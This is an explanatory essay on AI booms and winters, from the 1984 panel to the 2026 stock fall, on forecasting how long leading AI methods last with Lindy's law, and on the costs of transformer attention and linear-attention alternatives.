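Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel, which also included John McDermott, who built the expert system XCON. Drew McDermott said that experienced researchers felt a "deep unease" about how much people expected of AI. He described a worst case for five years later, in which the big government programs failed, the companies left and the money ran out. He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He then said he thought neither this outcome nor a milder version was very likely, which retellings tend to leave out.

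Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most worried panelist and in hindsight the most perceptive. He thought the public's beliefs were irrelevant but those of big business mattered a lot. Xerox, Texas Instruments, Exxon and others had set up AI groups, but there were far too few trained people to staff them, so many members had done little more than read a book. Schank expected these groups to disappoint their companies, whose presidents would then complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. He also worried that researchers were leaving science to build products, though he had just started a company himself. Ten years earlier he had told a colleague that he could solve certain problems in ten years, but he now thought they might take more than fifty.

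Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, correctly expected a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and expert systems, but he thought government funding would hold steady and probably grow. Someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had severely cut speech recognition after a program in the early 1970s that people saw as a failure. Ohlander replied that most of the agency's AI program had survived intact, which fits Haigh's view of the 1970s. He said the chances of a repeat were "nil", but DARPA dropped the land vehicle a little over three years later.

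B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink instead of bursting. He expected useful techniques to end up in products that were 10% AI and 90% other things. He was too hopeful about the bubble, but he was right about the products. Database companies later built rule processing into ordinary business software.

John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would stop buying AI systems. He said they might misjudge four things: what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would be wrong. In each case, he thought they would just become better informed. Many did, but they also stopped buying afterwards.

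Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, talked mainly about the public. He had found that people feared losing their jobs and privacy to computers about as strongly as they hoped for better schools and health care, and he urged researchers to take those fears seriously.

An audience member from a large company said it was already trying to drop the term "AI". A mathematician, whose field had gone from a shortage of PhDs to a glut in the 1960s, advised young researchers to have another name ready for what they did. Someone else asked if AI might be like the airship, or like television, which had taken decades to succeed. The same person cited steam turbines as a technology that was no longer a major commercial force. At the time, steam turbines generated most of the world's electricity.

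Drew McDermott's worst case had seven parts, and five years took it to August 1989.

| Worst case | What had happened by August 1989 |
|---|---|
| The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses as autonomous vehicles fail | Mostly true: DARPA had dropped the vehicle and changed its priorities |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere | Unclear until the project ended in 1992 |
| Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | False: it funded the project to the end, then started another |
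| Every startup fails | False: Lisp Machines had failed, but four leading expert system companies lasted until at least 1998 |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Partly true: many had, but DEC was still maintaining its systems |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | False: money was scarcer and went more to specific applications |
| Everybody renames their projects | Partly true, and more so in the 1990s |

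Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the apocalypse was taking place "just as described", and *Someone Said This Would Happen*, from A History of AI, says the scenario came true in three years instead of five. Both give the scenario too much credit. Only one of its seven parts had mostly come true by the deadline, and three were false. AI still went through its worst slump so far, which shows that a winter can begin before most of the scenario has come true.

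### Crashes, winters and the end of a method

Share prices can fall without causing a funding winter, and a method can stay in use through either. The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, fell by a third in 2022, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost half its value. ChatGPT came out that November, and the AI boom followed.

The dot-com crash combined a market collapse with a funding winter. In the late 1990s investors bid up almost any company with a website. The Nasdaq then fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value. American venture capital investment dropped by about 80% from 2000 to 2003. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had borrowed heavily to build communications networks, went bankrupt.

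The internet itself kept growing on the same basic technology, from about 400 million people online in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. New owners bought much of the fiber-optic cable cheaply, which helped make sending video affordable a few years later.

If AI investment crashed, investors would probably leave less behind than those who paid for fiber networks, because fiber stays useful for decades while AI chips lose much of their value in about five years. The buildings, power connections and trained models would outlast a crash, but someone would have to pay for new chips.

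Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In disillusionment, people discover that the technology can't do what they hoped, as with expert systems. In realism, the excitement fades gradually and people keep the uses that work. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations, and the internet is his example. But internet investors went through disillusionment first, so in 2002 the boom would have seemed to have ended that way.

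### The market fall of 2026

The Nasdaq reached a record on October 6, 2026. A month later the Democrats won the midterm elections, and investors feared new limits on data center construction. The index fell 5.5% to 24,315 on November 5, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). It was then about 12% below its peak, a drop traders call a correction, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

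Rising interest rates had already hurt smaller companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of AI chips, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value since the October record, and the cost of insuring its debt against default was the highest ever. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028.

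By November 20 the Nasdaq was down to 22,618 and Nvidia had lost more than 40% since its October peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Some of Nvidia's trouble had little to do with demand for AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, and regulators were reportedly examining its accounting. When the board reinstated Huang on November 23, the shares rose 31% in a day (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound*, 2026). The rise probably reflected his return more than any change in views about what AI can do.

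The index closed at 24,187 on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). After a month of large swings, it was less than 1% below its November 5 close. So far this fall is much smaller than the one in 2022, let alone the one in 2000.

### McDermott's list in December 2026

The list needs some translation, because companies now pay for most of what governments paid for in 1984.

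- The closest thing to the Strategic Computing Initiative is the construction of data centers. Voters and lenders have become warier of it, but it is going ahead.
- China has taken Japan's place as the feared rival. Its companies already have AI models in wide use, which the Fifth Generation project never achieved, and its government shows no sign of leaving computing.
- The startups are alive. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. They dipped below that price within a week, then rose 16% on the last day of the month (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound*, 2026).
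- Large companies are still interested. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares between them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally* (2026). Microsoft, though, is supervising some of its suppliers' data center projects more closely.
- Money is available but harder to get. Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, found Wall Street still convinced that AI would transform the economy, even as investors were "pulling back funding".
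- Nobody is hiding the name. Senator counted 264 papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title at the American AI association's 2025 conference, up from 72 in 2024 and two in 2023.

Nothing on the list has come true. Nothing on it had come true in August 1984 either, only about three years before the collapse, so although the list is a reasonable way to tell that a winter hasn't arrived, it is a poor way to predict one.

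### The case for a coming winter

The best argument for a winter is that companies that have planned for rapid growth can get into trouble if their revenue stops growing. OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualized revenue at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter.

Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 7% to build data centers and has to replace everything in them after five years. It needs $20 billion a year to cover replacements and $7 billion for interest in the first year, or $27 billion before paying for electricity or staff. At 5% interest, it would still need $25 billion. So higher rates don't raise the cost much by themselves. They are more dangerous if they make lenders unwilling to lend at all, because the company has to keep buying new chips.

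Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, expects the bond market to cause the damage in this way. The Chinese business site Huxiu summarized his October essay for *Foreign Affairs* in *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). Sharma thinks AI shares are too expensive and too widely owned, and that companies have invested and borrowed too much. He expects leases and other debts that don't appear on balance sheets to add about $3 trillion over the next decade.

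He also objects to circular financing, in which a technology company invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the investor's products. The investor's revenue rises although no outside customer has paid for anything. The $26 billion for Anthropic's shares is less reassuring than it first appears because some of it may be circular. The buyers include AMD and Micron, which make chips for AI data centers.

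Schank's worry from 1984 applies too. Senator cites a survey in which 78% of organizations used AI for at least one function, and an MIT project that found 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. This mix of wide use and failing pilots sounds a lot like what happened with corporate AI groups in the 1980s. But a pilot is cheap to stop, and staff who give up on an official project may keep using a chatbot for their own work.

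A study by economists at Cambridge and London Business School put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% in September 2026. They used a language model to score articles from 170 years of *The Economist* for signs of speculation, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The same method gives 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. The economists found that the press "cries wolf" constantly, so the reliability of these estimates depends heavily on how well their models correct for false alarms. Even if AI is in a bubble, the dot-com comparison suggests that a technology can do very well after a bubble.

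### The case against

AI now has paying customers on a scale it never had before. OpenAI's annualized revenue alone is more than 15 times what investors put into expert systems in 1985, adjusted for inflation. Despite its debts, CoreWeave's revenue was 168% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

The technology is also still improving quickly. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can finish show no sign of a slowdown, whereas DARPA and its contractors spent four years on a vehicle that never worked well enough. Investors can lose patience with a technology that works, as they did in 2000, but they are much less likely to stay away from it for twenty years.

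An Allianz strategist attributed the November fall to changes in sentiment and interest rates, "rather than a deterioration in fundamentals". Allianz sells investments, so its strategist has a reason to say this, and revenue is a fundamental, which at OpenAI has been flat. But two months is a short time, and OpenAI's customers may have gone to its rivals.

A crash looks considerably more likely than a winter like that of the 1990s. If lenders pulled out, some AI companies would fail and the rest would train fewer large models, but most people could keep using AI, because running a finished model costs far less than developing a new one. A long winter would probably also require that models stop improving or that customers decide the improvements aren't worth paying for. Neither had happened by early December.

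### What a winter would look like in the figures

AI winters have no agreed threshold, although the forecasting site Metaculus has an index for them. The thresholds below are high so that one bad year wouldn't count.

| Measure | Sign of a winter | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | Down by half or more for at least two years | Over $252 billion in 2024 |
| AI companies' revenue | Falling across the industry for a year | OpenAI flat for two months; CoreWeave up 168% in a year |
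| Number of users | Falling for a year | Almost a billion in early 2026 |
| AI research papers | Falling, whatever method they are about | LLM papers at one leading conference up from 72 to 264 in a year |

The rows matter more in combination than individually. If investment halved while the number of users kept rising, AI would be repeating the dot-com crash. If both fell for several years, that would be an AI winter. If papers about LLMs became rare while papers about another kind of model became common, the field would be changing methods, and investment might not fall.

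Share prices are the fastest of these signals but the least reliable. Yearly investment totals are much better evidence but come out months late. The earliest reliable warning would probably be the spending plans that the largest technology companies announce with their quarterly results. If several of them cut their data center plans at once and blamed weak demand rather than local opposition or a power shortage, a funding winter would be a real possibility.

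## How long leading AI methods have lasted, and what that predicts

The history of AI funding is a poor guide to how long methods last, because a method can stay in use through an AI winter or be replaced during a boom. Several people have tried to measure this more directly, mostly by counting which methods appear in research papers. Two forecasts based on this kind of history are now old enough to check.

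### A different method every decade

Karen Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, looked for patterns in 25 years of AI research. Hao, writing for MIT Technology Review, downloaded the abstract of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, up to November 18, 2018. She then tracked how often particular words appeared each year and found three shifts:

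- In the late 1990s and early 2000s, machine learning overtook systems built on hand-written knowledge. Among the 100 most common words, those like "logic", "constraint" and "rule" fell the most, while those like "data", "network" and "performance" rose the most.
- In the early 2010s, neural networks pulled away from other ways of learning from data. Their rivals included Bayesian networks, which link events by their probabilities, and support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of examples.
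- In the last few years of the data, reinforcement learning grew quickly, after the program AlphaGo beat top players at Go.

Hao cautioned that the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and holds only a fraction of each year's research. Word counts may also include papers that mention a method only to say that another one beats it.

From this and the earlier history, Hao concluded that nearly every decade had its own leading technique. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that every decade brings a heated competition between ideas until everyone suddenly converges on one. In Hao's paraphrase, he expected the 2020s to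 be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. He didn't name a successor.

### How that forecast turned out

Domingos has been wrong in predicting that a different approach to learning would lead in the 2020s. Deep learning has led for the first seven years of the decade, and even if something displaced it in 2028, deep learning would still have led for most of the decade.

He did much better at the narrower levels. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) tracked the computing power used to train notable AI systems. In 2017, language models used far less than the largest systems, but their training compute grew by a factor of about 9.5 a year and caught up around the middle of 2020, close to the release of OpenAI's GPT-3. A new kind of model therefore took over almost exactly when the decade began, and it used a different architecture from the networks that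 had made deep learning famous. Reinforcement learning also kept growing, but as a stage in training LLMs.

Part of the trouble was that Hao's list is organized by decade, so it gives each method about ten years. Only the later entries could come from her data. Even those are doubtful, since she describes "steady competition" among several methods through the 1990s and 2000s, which doesn't sound like a series of methods each dominating in turn.

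Neighboring entries on the list also belong together, because knowledge-based systems were a form of symbolic AI, and Bayesian networks and support vector machines were both statistical methods. Merging them leaves three approaches before deep learning. Neural networks led for about 11 years (from about 1958 to 1969), symbolic AI for about 21 (to about 1990) and statistical methods for about 22 (to 2012). Deep learning had led for only six years when Domingos made his forecast, so this version of the history gave much less reason to expect its lead to end in the 2020s.

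### Church's pendulum

*A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Kenneth Church, 2011) describes a similar pattern in language research, in which the field swings every couple of decades between rationalism, which relies on rules and theories of language, and empiricism, which relies on data. Empiricism led in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s. For the 2010s, Church wrote "A Return to Rationalism?"

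Church helped cause the latest swing. An analysis of 16,500 papers in computational linguistics dated the start of the swing to 1988 and credited two papers, one of them his. Surveys of the field's main conference confirm that statistical papers went from rare to nearly universal in about a decade. The evidence for a repeating cycle is much weaker. Church used data to fit the line for the recent shift, but he acknowledged drawing the longer oscillation "to make a point".

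Church had a reason to expect a change. Many language programs of the time used n-grams, which are short runs of words. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. In the sentence "The man who said that the trains were late is arriving today", the word "is" has to agree with "man", which is eight words earlier and too far back for a trigram model to use. Church's generation still had plenty of problems that short runs of words could solve, but he expected the next generation to run out of them. He thought researchers would need grammar to go further, and he predicted that machine translation would use "richer and richer linguistic representations".

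Deep learning displaced the older statistical methods when Church had predicted a change, but the field never went back to rules as he had expected. Google's 2016 translation system learned its own representations, with less built-in linguistics than Church had expected. Transformers then handled relationships between distant words by learning which words to compare. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, could take in 512 words at once. Church was right that the difficulty of relating distant words would bring down the methods of his day, but wrong about what would solve it.

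In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Mark Liberman (2021) acknowledged that the next generation had rebelled as predicted, but with neural networks, and they relabeled the 2010s "Empiricism III". They also called the pendulum metaphor "unfortunate" because several approaches usually coexist, sometimes in one person's work.

They then used the same history to predict whether there would be a future beyond BERT. Their answer was "Probably so", given "that history of paradigm changes every few decades". They thought a change was due, probably to a new mixture of logic, probability and neural networks, and pointed to a $2 billion DARPA program to give machines something like common sense.

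BERT did lose its place within a few years, but to larger transformers that generate text. Some of what Church and Liberman wanted also came about without the new mixture. They described wide interest in systems that could learn a task from a few examples, and LLMs can now do this from examples in a prompt. Data-driven methods have led language research for about 36 years, much longer than one of Church's swings.

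### Newer counts and the eras of compute

Other counts of papers give the same order of methods. *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles* (2020) examined which algorithms researchers named in papers at the main computational linguistics conference. Grammars led before 1996, then statistical methods did, and later deep learning. But a method can stay in use long after it loses its lead. Context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of phrases, was still among the ten most-named algorithms after 2000.

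Bao and Li studied both researchers' careers and the field as a whole, covering 27,814 papers from 2003 to 2022. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others had founded ICLR, a conference for deep learning, in 2013. Bao and Li used the most distinctive words in each abstract to compare ICLR's topics with those of two older machine learning conferences. The older conferences grew steadily more like ICLR. This is good evidence that deep learning spread, but it is a poor test of whether another method has replaced it. The three conferences would also have converged if everyone at ICLR had moved on to a new method and the other two had followed.

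Computing power gives a different division of the history. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) estimated the computing used to train more than 120 milestone systems, going back to 1952:

| Era | Approximate start | Computing per system doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952 | 20 months |
| Deep learning | 2010 to 2012 | 6 months |
| Large scale | 2015 to 2016 | 10 months |

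The systems in the large-scale era came from big companies and used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as others of the same year. Epoch AI called this era one of its more speculative findings, and the era has become less distinct since. In 2024, with three times as much data, Epoch found that computing for notable systems had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, still doubling about every six months. Growth among the largest systems slowed around 2018, but the date and size of the slowdown depended on choices such as whether to include two versions of AlphaGo.

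The start of deep learning is easy to see in these figures, but the field's switch to the transformer, introduced in 2017, is hard to see because computing kept growing at about the old rate. For frontier language models, it has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A successor to the transformer could also leave the growth rate about the same, at least if it ran well on the same chips.

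### The Lindy formula

Lindy's law gives an estimate without any list of past methods. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians guessed how long a show would run from how long it had run already. The usual derivation goes like this:

1. Suppose something is T years old, and you want the chance that it lasts at least t more years.
2. Assume you are looking at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
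3. It will last at least t more years if its total life is at least T + t. This is the same as saying that the fraction already passed is at most T/(T + t).
4. A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a chance x of being at most x. The answer is therefore T/(T + t).

Setting this equal to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives t = T/3, T and 3T. So something that has lasted T years has a 25% chance of ending within the next T/3 years, a 50% chance of ending within the next T years and a 75% chance of ending within the next 3T years.

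J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, thought of this rule when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, and published it in *Nature* in 1993. The Wall was eight years old in 1969, so he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, as *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts.

In Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Alexander used the same rule to estimate when the next big idea in AI might come. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so he put the chance of an equally important discovery at 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, he put the chance at 25% within five years and 50% within 16. His arithmetic is right, and the rule also gives a 75% chance of the first kind of discovery within 27 years and of the second within 48.

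The formula also gives figures for the other things that could end:

| What could end | Counted from | Age in 2026 | 25% chance it ends within | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present wave | ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 1 year | 4 years | 12 years |
| LLMs as the leading kind of model | GPT-3, 2020 | 6 years | 2 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| The transformer | Publication, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
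| Deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Learning from data, in language research | About 1990 | 36 years | 12 years | 36 years | 108 years |

Alexander's figures are for the discovery of a new method, which then has to spread before it replaces the old one. The transformer could therefore easily remain the leading design for a few years after its successor is published.

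People use the name "Lindy's law" for more than one formula. John D. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, derives a general version in which the share of technologies that last at least x years is proportional to x to the power −c. Something that has lasted T years then has an average total life of cT/(c − 1), if c is more than 1. Gott's rule corresponds to c = 1, where the average is infinite because a few things last so long. For the average remaining life to equal the present age, c has to be 2, and the chance of lasting t more years becomes (T/(T + t))². Compared with Gott's rule, this raises the transformer's chance of ending within three years from 25% to 44% and cuts its median remaining life from nine years to less than four.

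### Testing the formula from January 2019

Hao's article came out on January 25, 2019, about 6.3 years after AlexNet's win in 2012. At that point, the formula would have given deep learning a chance of 6.3/(6.3 + 7.9), or 44%, of lasting another 7.9 years, to December 2026, as it has. It would have given a 37% chance of lasting through the end of 2029.

Anyone who used the formula in 2019 would therefore have leaned slightly toward Domingos's prediction. Under the formula, deep learning had a 44% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against the formula. It is stronger evidence against Domingos, who sounded more confident.

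The chance of deep learning lasting to December 2026 depends on the start date used. Epoch prefers 2010, arguing that some systems before AlexNet already had the main features of deep learning. This raises the chance to 54%. Bao and Li treat 2013 as the first year of the new era, which leaves it at 44%. For machine learning as a whole, which took over the field around 2000 in Hao's data, the chance would have been 71%.

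The formula would have been badly wrong about recurrent networks, a shorter-lived method. By mid-2017 they had led work on text for about three years, so the formula would have given them an even chance of keeping their lead until 2020, but they lost it almost at once. Because the formula's estimate grows the longer a method leads, it is always longest just before the method loses its lead.

### What Gott's critics found

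The most thorough criticism of the rule is *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), by Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico. Caves accepts the derivation for something whose age you don't know. About half the people in a crowd are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a particular 60-year-old has an even chance of reaching 120.

Let S(x) be the share of similar things that last at least x years. Something of age T should be compared only with things that reached that age, so its chance of lasting t more years is S(T + t)/S(T). This equals Gott's T/(T + t) only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, so that half as many things last 20 years as last ten, and a quarter as many last 40. Gott's rule therefore depends on an assumption about lifetimes that its derivation doesn't seem to need. Ken Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible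 observers* (2002) reaches much the same conclusion. A long-lived thing is more likely to exist when you happen to look, and once you allow for this, you are left with what you already believed about its lifetime.

Caves made the point in 1999 by collecting the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six had died by 2008, before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

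Gott's successes are also less impressive than they seem. He usually gives a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. For the transformer, the range is about 12 weeks to 351 years. A forecast that wide is nearly certain to come true, but it doesn't help a company decide what to build.

Caves does accept Gott's formula in one case, as the best bet available when you can't identify a natural time scale for a thing. Dogs and most human institutions have an obvious time scale. AI methods have some weak ones, such as the few years between generations of chips or the length of a researcher's career. You can't predict when a method will end from any of these, so the formula is more defensible for the transformer than for a dog.

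Alexander's question is about waiting for an event, and Caves also has an example of that. In June 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for 99 years. Gott's rule gave an even chance that they would wait at least 99 more. If each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every season, the probability of waiting that much longer was only 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. The equal-chances estimate, based on how often a team wins, had put the chance of a win by then at 26%, a better forecast than the roughly 8% from Gott's rule, which uses only the length of the wait so far.

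### Why survival can still be evidence

In *The Lindy Effect*, Toby Ord (2023) gives a better reason to take the law seriously. He shows that it appears even when each thing has a constant risk of ending, as long as you don't know what that risk is. Many people wrongly assume that things must become sturdier with age for the law to hold. Researchers have confirmed the law for some categories of things but not for others.

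If half of all new AI methods had a 30% chance of losing their lead each year and the other half had a 3% chance, the best estimate of a new method's yearly risk would be 16.5%. After nine years, only 4% of the fragile methods would still lead, compared with 76% of the durable ones. A method still leading then would be about 95% likely to be durable, so the estimate of its yearly risk would fall to 4.4%, even though its actual risk had not changed.

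This seems to fit architectures fairly well, since researchers propose many designs and most disappear quickly. It gives some reason to predict more remaining years for the transformer in 2026 than in 2018, when it was one year old.

Age doesn't always improve the odds of survival, though. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) found that among artiodactyls, the mammal group that includes deer and pigs, a species' chance of extinction didn't depend on how long it had existed. To find out how age affects AI methods, you would have to fit a curve to many lifetimes. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) does this for facts in a database, using a number called the shape parameter. If it is below 1, old facts are less likely to change than new ones, as in Lindy's law. If it is above 1, they are more likely to change, and at exactly 1 age makes no difference. Three completed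 approaches to AI are far too few to estimate the shape parameter for AI methods.

### What counts as the same method

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post, asks how to define the thing whose age is being measured. This is a serious problem for AI because researchers have used the term "language model" for decades while changing nearly everything it refers to. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) compares it to the ship of Theseus, which was replaced plank by plank. Language models are older than deep learning if dated by their name, but today's are much younger if dated by their methods.

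Alexander's list of landmarks includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If either counted as a new paradigm, the same rule would predict the next one in two to four years instead of nine. Alexander doesn't count them because he is asking about discoveries as large as the transformer. That is reasonable, but people usually can't tell how large a discovery was until years afterward.

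The figures for different levels are also implausible when taken together. The formula gives the transformer a 36% chance of ending within five years and deep learning a 24% chance. But the end of deep learning would end the transformer too, which leaves only a 12% chance that another deep network replaces the transformer. This implies that if the transformer ended, deep learning would probably end with it. The opposite has happened since 2012, with deep learning lasting while designs within it were replaced. Either the estimate for the transformer is too low or the one for deep learning is too high, and quite possibly both.

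### Few cases, and one that hasn't ended

The three earlier approaches allow a rough check that doesn't use Lindy's law. The field changed its main approach three times between 1958 and 2012, or once every 18 years. Including the years since 2012, in which no change occurred, gives three changes in about 69 years, or one every 23. The second figure is the better estimate, because leaving out a method that is still in use makes methods look shorter-lived than they are.

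| Estimate for deep learning | Lasts 3 more years | 10 more years | 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy formula, counted from 2012 | 82% | 58% | 32% |
| Constant risk, one change every 18 years | 85% | 57% | 19% |
| Constant risk, one change every 23 years | 88% | 65% | 27% |

The three estimates are close for the next ten years, so the choice of formula matters less than it seemed. But they are all based on the same few events, and using different dates for the start or end of symbolic AI could change them considerably.

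The early cases may not be comparable either. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, who described many cyclical patterns but also changes with no historical parallel, including in the software that researchers share. Shared tools make it easy to try small variations on the leading method, but they could make a very different method harder to try, because someone would first have to build tools for it.

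The moment when people ask how long a method will last isn't random either, because they rarely ask while it is obscure. Hao wrote about the end of deep learning at the height of its fame, and Alexander wrote during an even bigger boom. If people mostly ask near the peak, the method is probably further through its life than the formula assumes.

### A growing and partly automated workforce

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. Far more people work on AI in 2026 than in 1990, and AI systems now do part of the research. Alexander therefore regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on how long the next discovery will take.

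One way to test this is to assume that a method's chance of survival depends on how many papers have appeared since it started, instead of how many years have passed. The formula then becomes the number of papers so far divided by the number there will be at the later date. If the number of papers doubles every two years, the median remaining life of the nine-year-old transformer falls from nine years to about two.

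However, the same calculation applied to January 2019 gives deep learning only a 6% chance of lasting until December 2026, compared with 44% when based on calendar time. Deep learning did last, which is a fairly strong reason to doubt that turnover speeds up in proportion to the number of papers. Most of the extra researchers were improving deep learning, which helped it keep its lead.

AI systems that do research could have the same effect. Companies can use them to look for new architectures, but also to make the present ones faster and cheaper, where results are easier to check and useful sooner. If automation made the search for alternatives twice as fast and did nothing for the transformer, the quartiles for its remaining lifetime would shrink from 3, 9 and 27 years to 1.5, 4.5 and 13.5. If automation helped the transformer just as much, they might hardly change. In such cases, Caves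 advises watching the thing itself, because current information about it is usually more useful than any general rule about lifetimes.

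## Whether the transformer is already being displaced

Several companies publish their models' designs, so outsiders can see how far these designs have moved from the 2017 transformer. In 2026, some of the best downloadable models use ordinary attention in only a quarter of their layers. Others use a modified form of attention in every layer. Developers made both changes mainly to cut costs.

### How attention works and what it costs

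A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, attention works like this:

1. The network multiplies each token's representation by three tables of learned weights. This gives three lists of numbers, called the token's query, key and value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A high score means a good match.
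3. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.
4. It adds up the tokens' values in those proportions and passes the result on.

A transformer compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so it can connect two related words however many others come between them. In each layer, the first token of a 1,000-token text needs one comparison and the last needs 1,000, for a total of about 500,000. A text ten times as long needs about 50 million, or a hundred times as many.

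Computation in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so attention was a modest share of the computation when GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens. It is a much larger share for a coding agent that works with a million. Memory is also a problem, because the system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts the cache at about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights and a million tokens of text.

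### The proof that the cost is unavoidable

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general if a well-known conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, is true. The conjecture is about puzzles in which you set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the conjecture is that no method does substantially better on all such puzzles. Formally, for every ε above 0, there is some k for which no algorithm can finish in about 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

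The hypothesis is connected to attention through a search problem. Suppose you have n lists of numbers and want to know whether any two have a dot product of zero. The dot product is the same multiply-and-add calculation that attention uses. If the hypothesis is true, no method is much faster than checking all the pairs, which takes about n² steps. A much faster way to calculate attention would also give a faster way to find such a pair.

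The proof applies to the worst possible inputs, and ordinary text may be easier. It also left open whether an algorithm that makes random choices could do better. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) proves further limits using a version of the hypothesis that covers such algorithms. Dubach lists the 2022 result among proofs that the transformer has a ceiling, but it limits only how efficiently a transformer can process long text, not what it can do with that text.

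The 2022 paper also shows that if the network scores matches with a polynomial instead of an exponential, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. This is no longer standard attention, though, and may not be a good enough substitute.

### Linear attention and state-space models

The simplest polynomial is the score itself, and using it in place of the exponential gives linear attention. For a query q, the output is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all the tokens so far. This equals Mq, where M = Σvᵢkᵢᵀ is a single table of numbers. The network can add each new token to M and then discard the token. If keys and values are 128 numbers long, M contains 16,384 numbers whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million.

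But M fills up. A table of that size can return at most 128 unrelated values exactly, and after that they begin to interfere with one another. A newer version, Gated DeltaNet, uses the space better. Before it stores a value v under a key k, it computes what M already returns for k and writes only the difference, so M becomes αM + β(v − αMk)kᵀ. α makes old entries fade, and β controls how strongly the new one is written. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.

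State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, have a similar design, derived from the mathematics of control systems. They keep a list of numbers, the state h, and update it with each input x by the rule h ← Ah + Bx. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who designed Mamba, showed in 2024 that a large family of these models can be rewritten as a form of attention.

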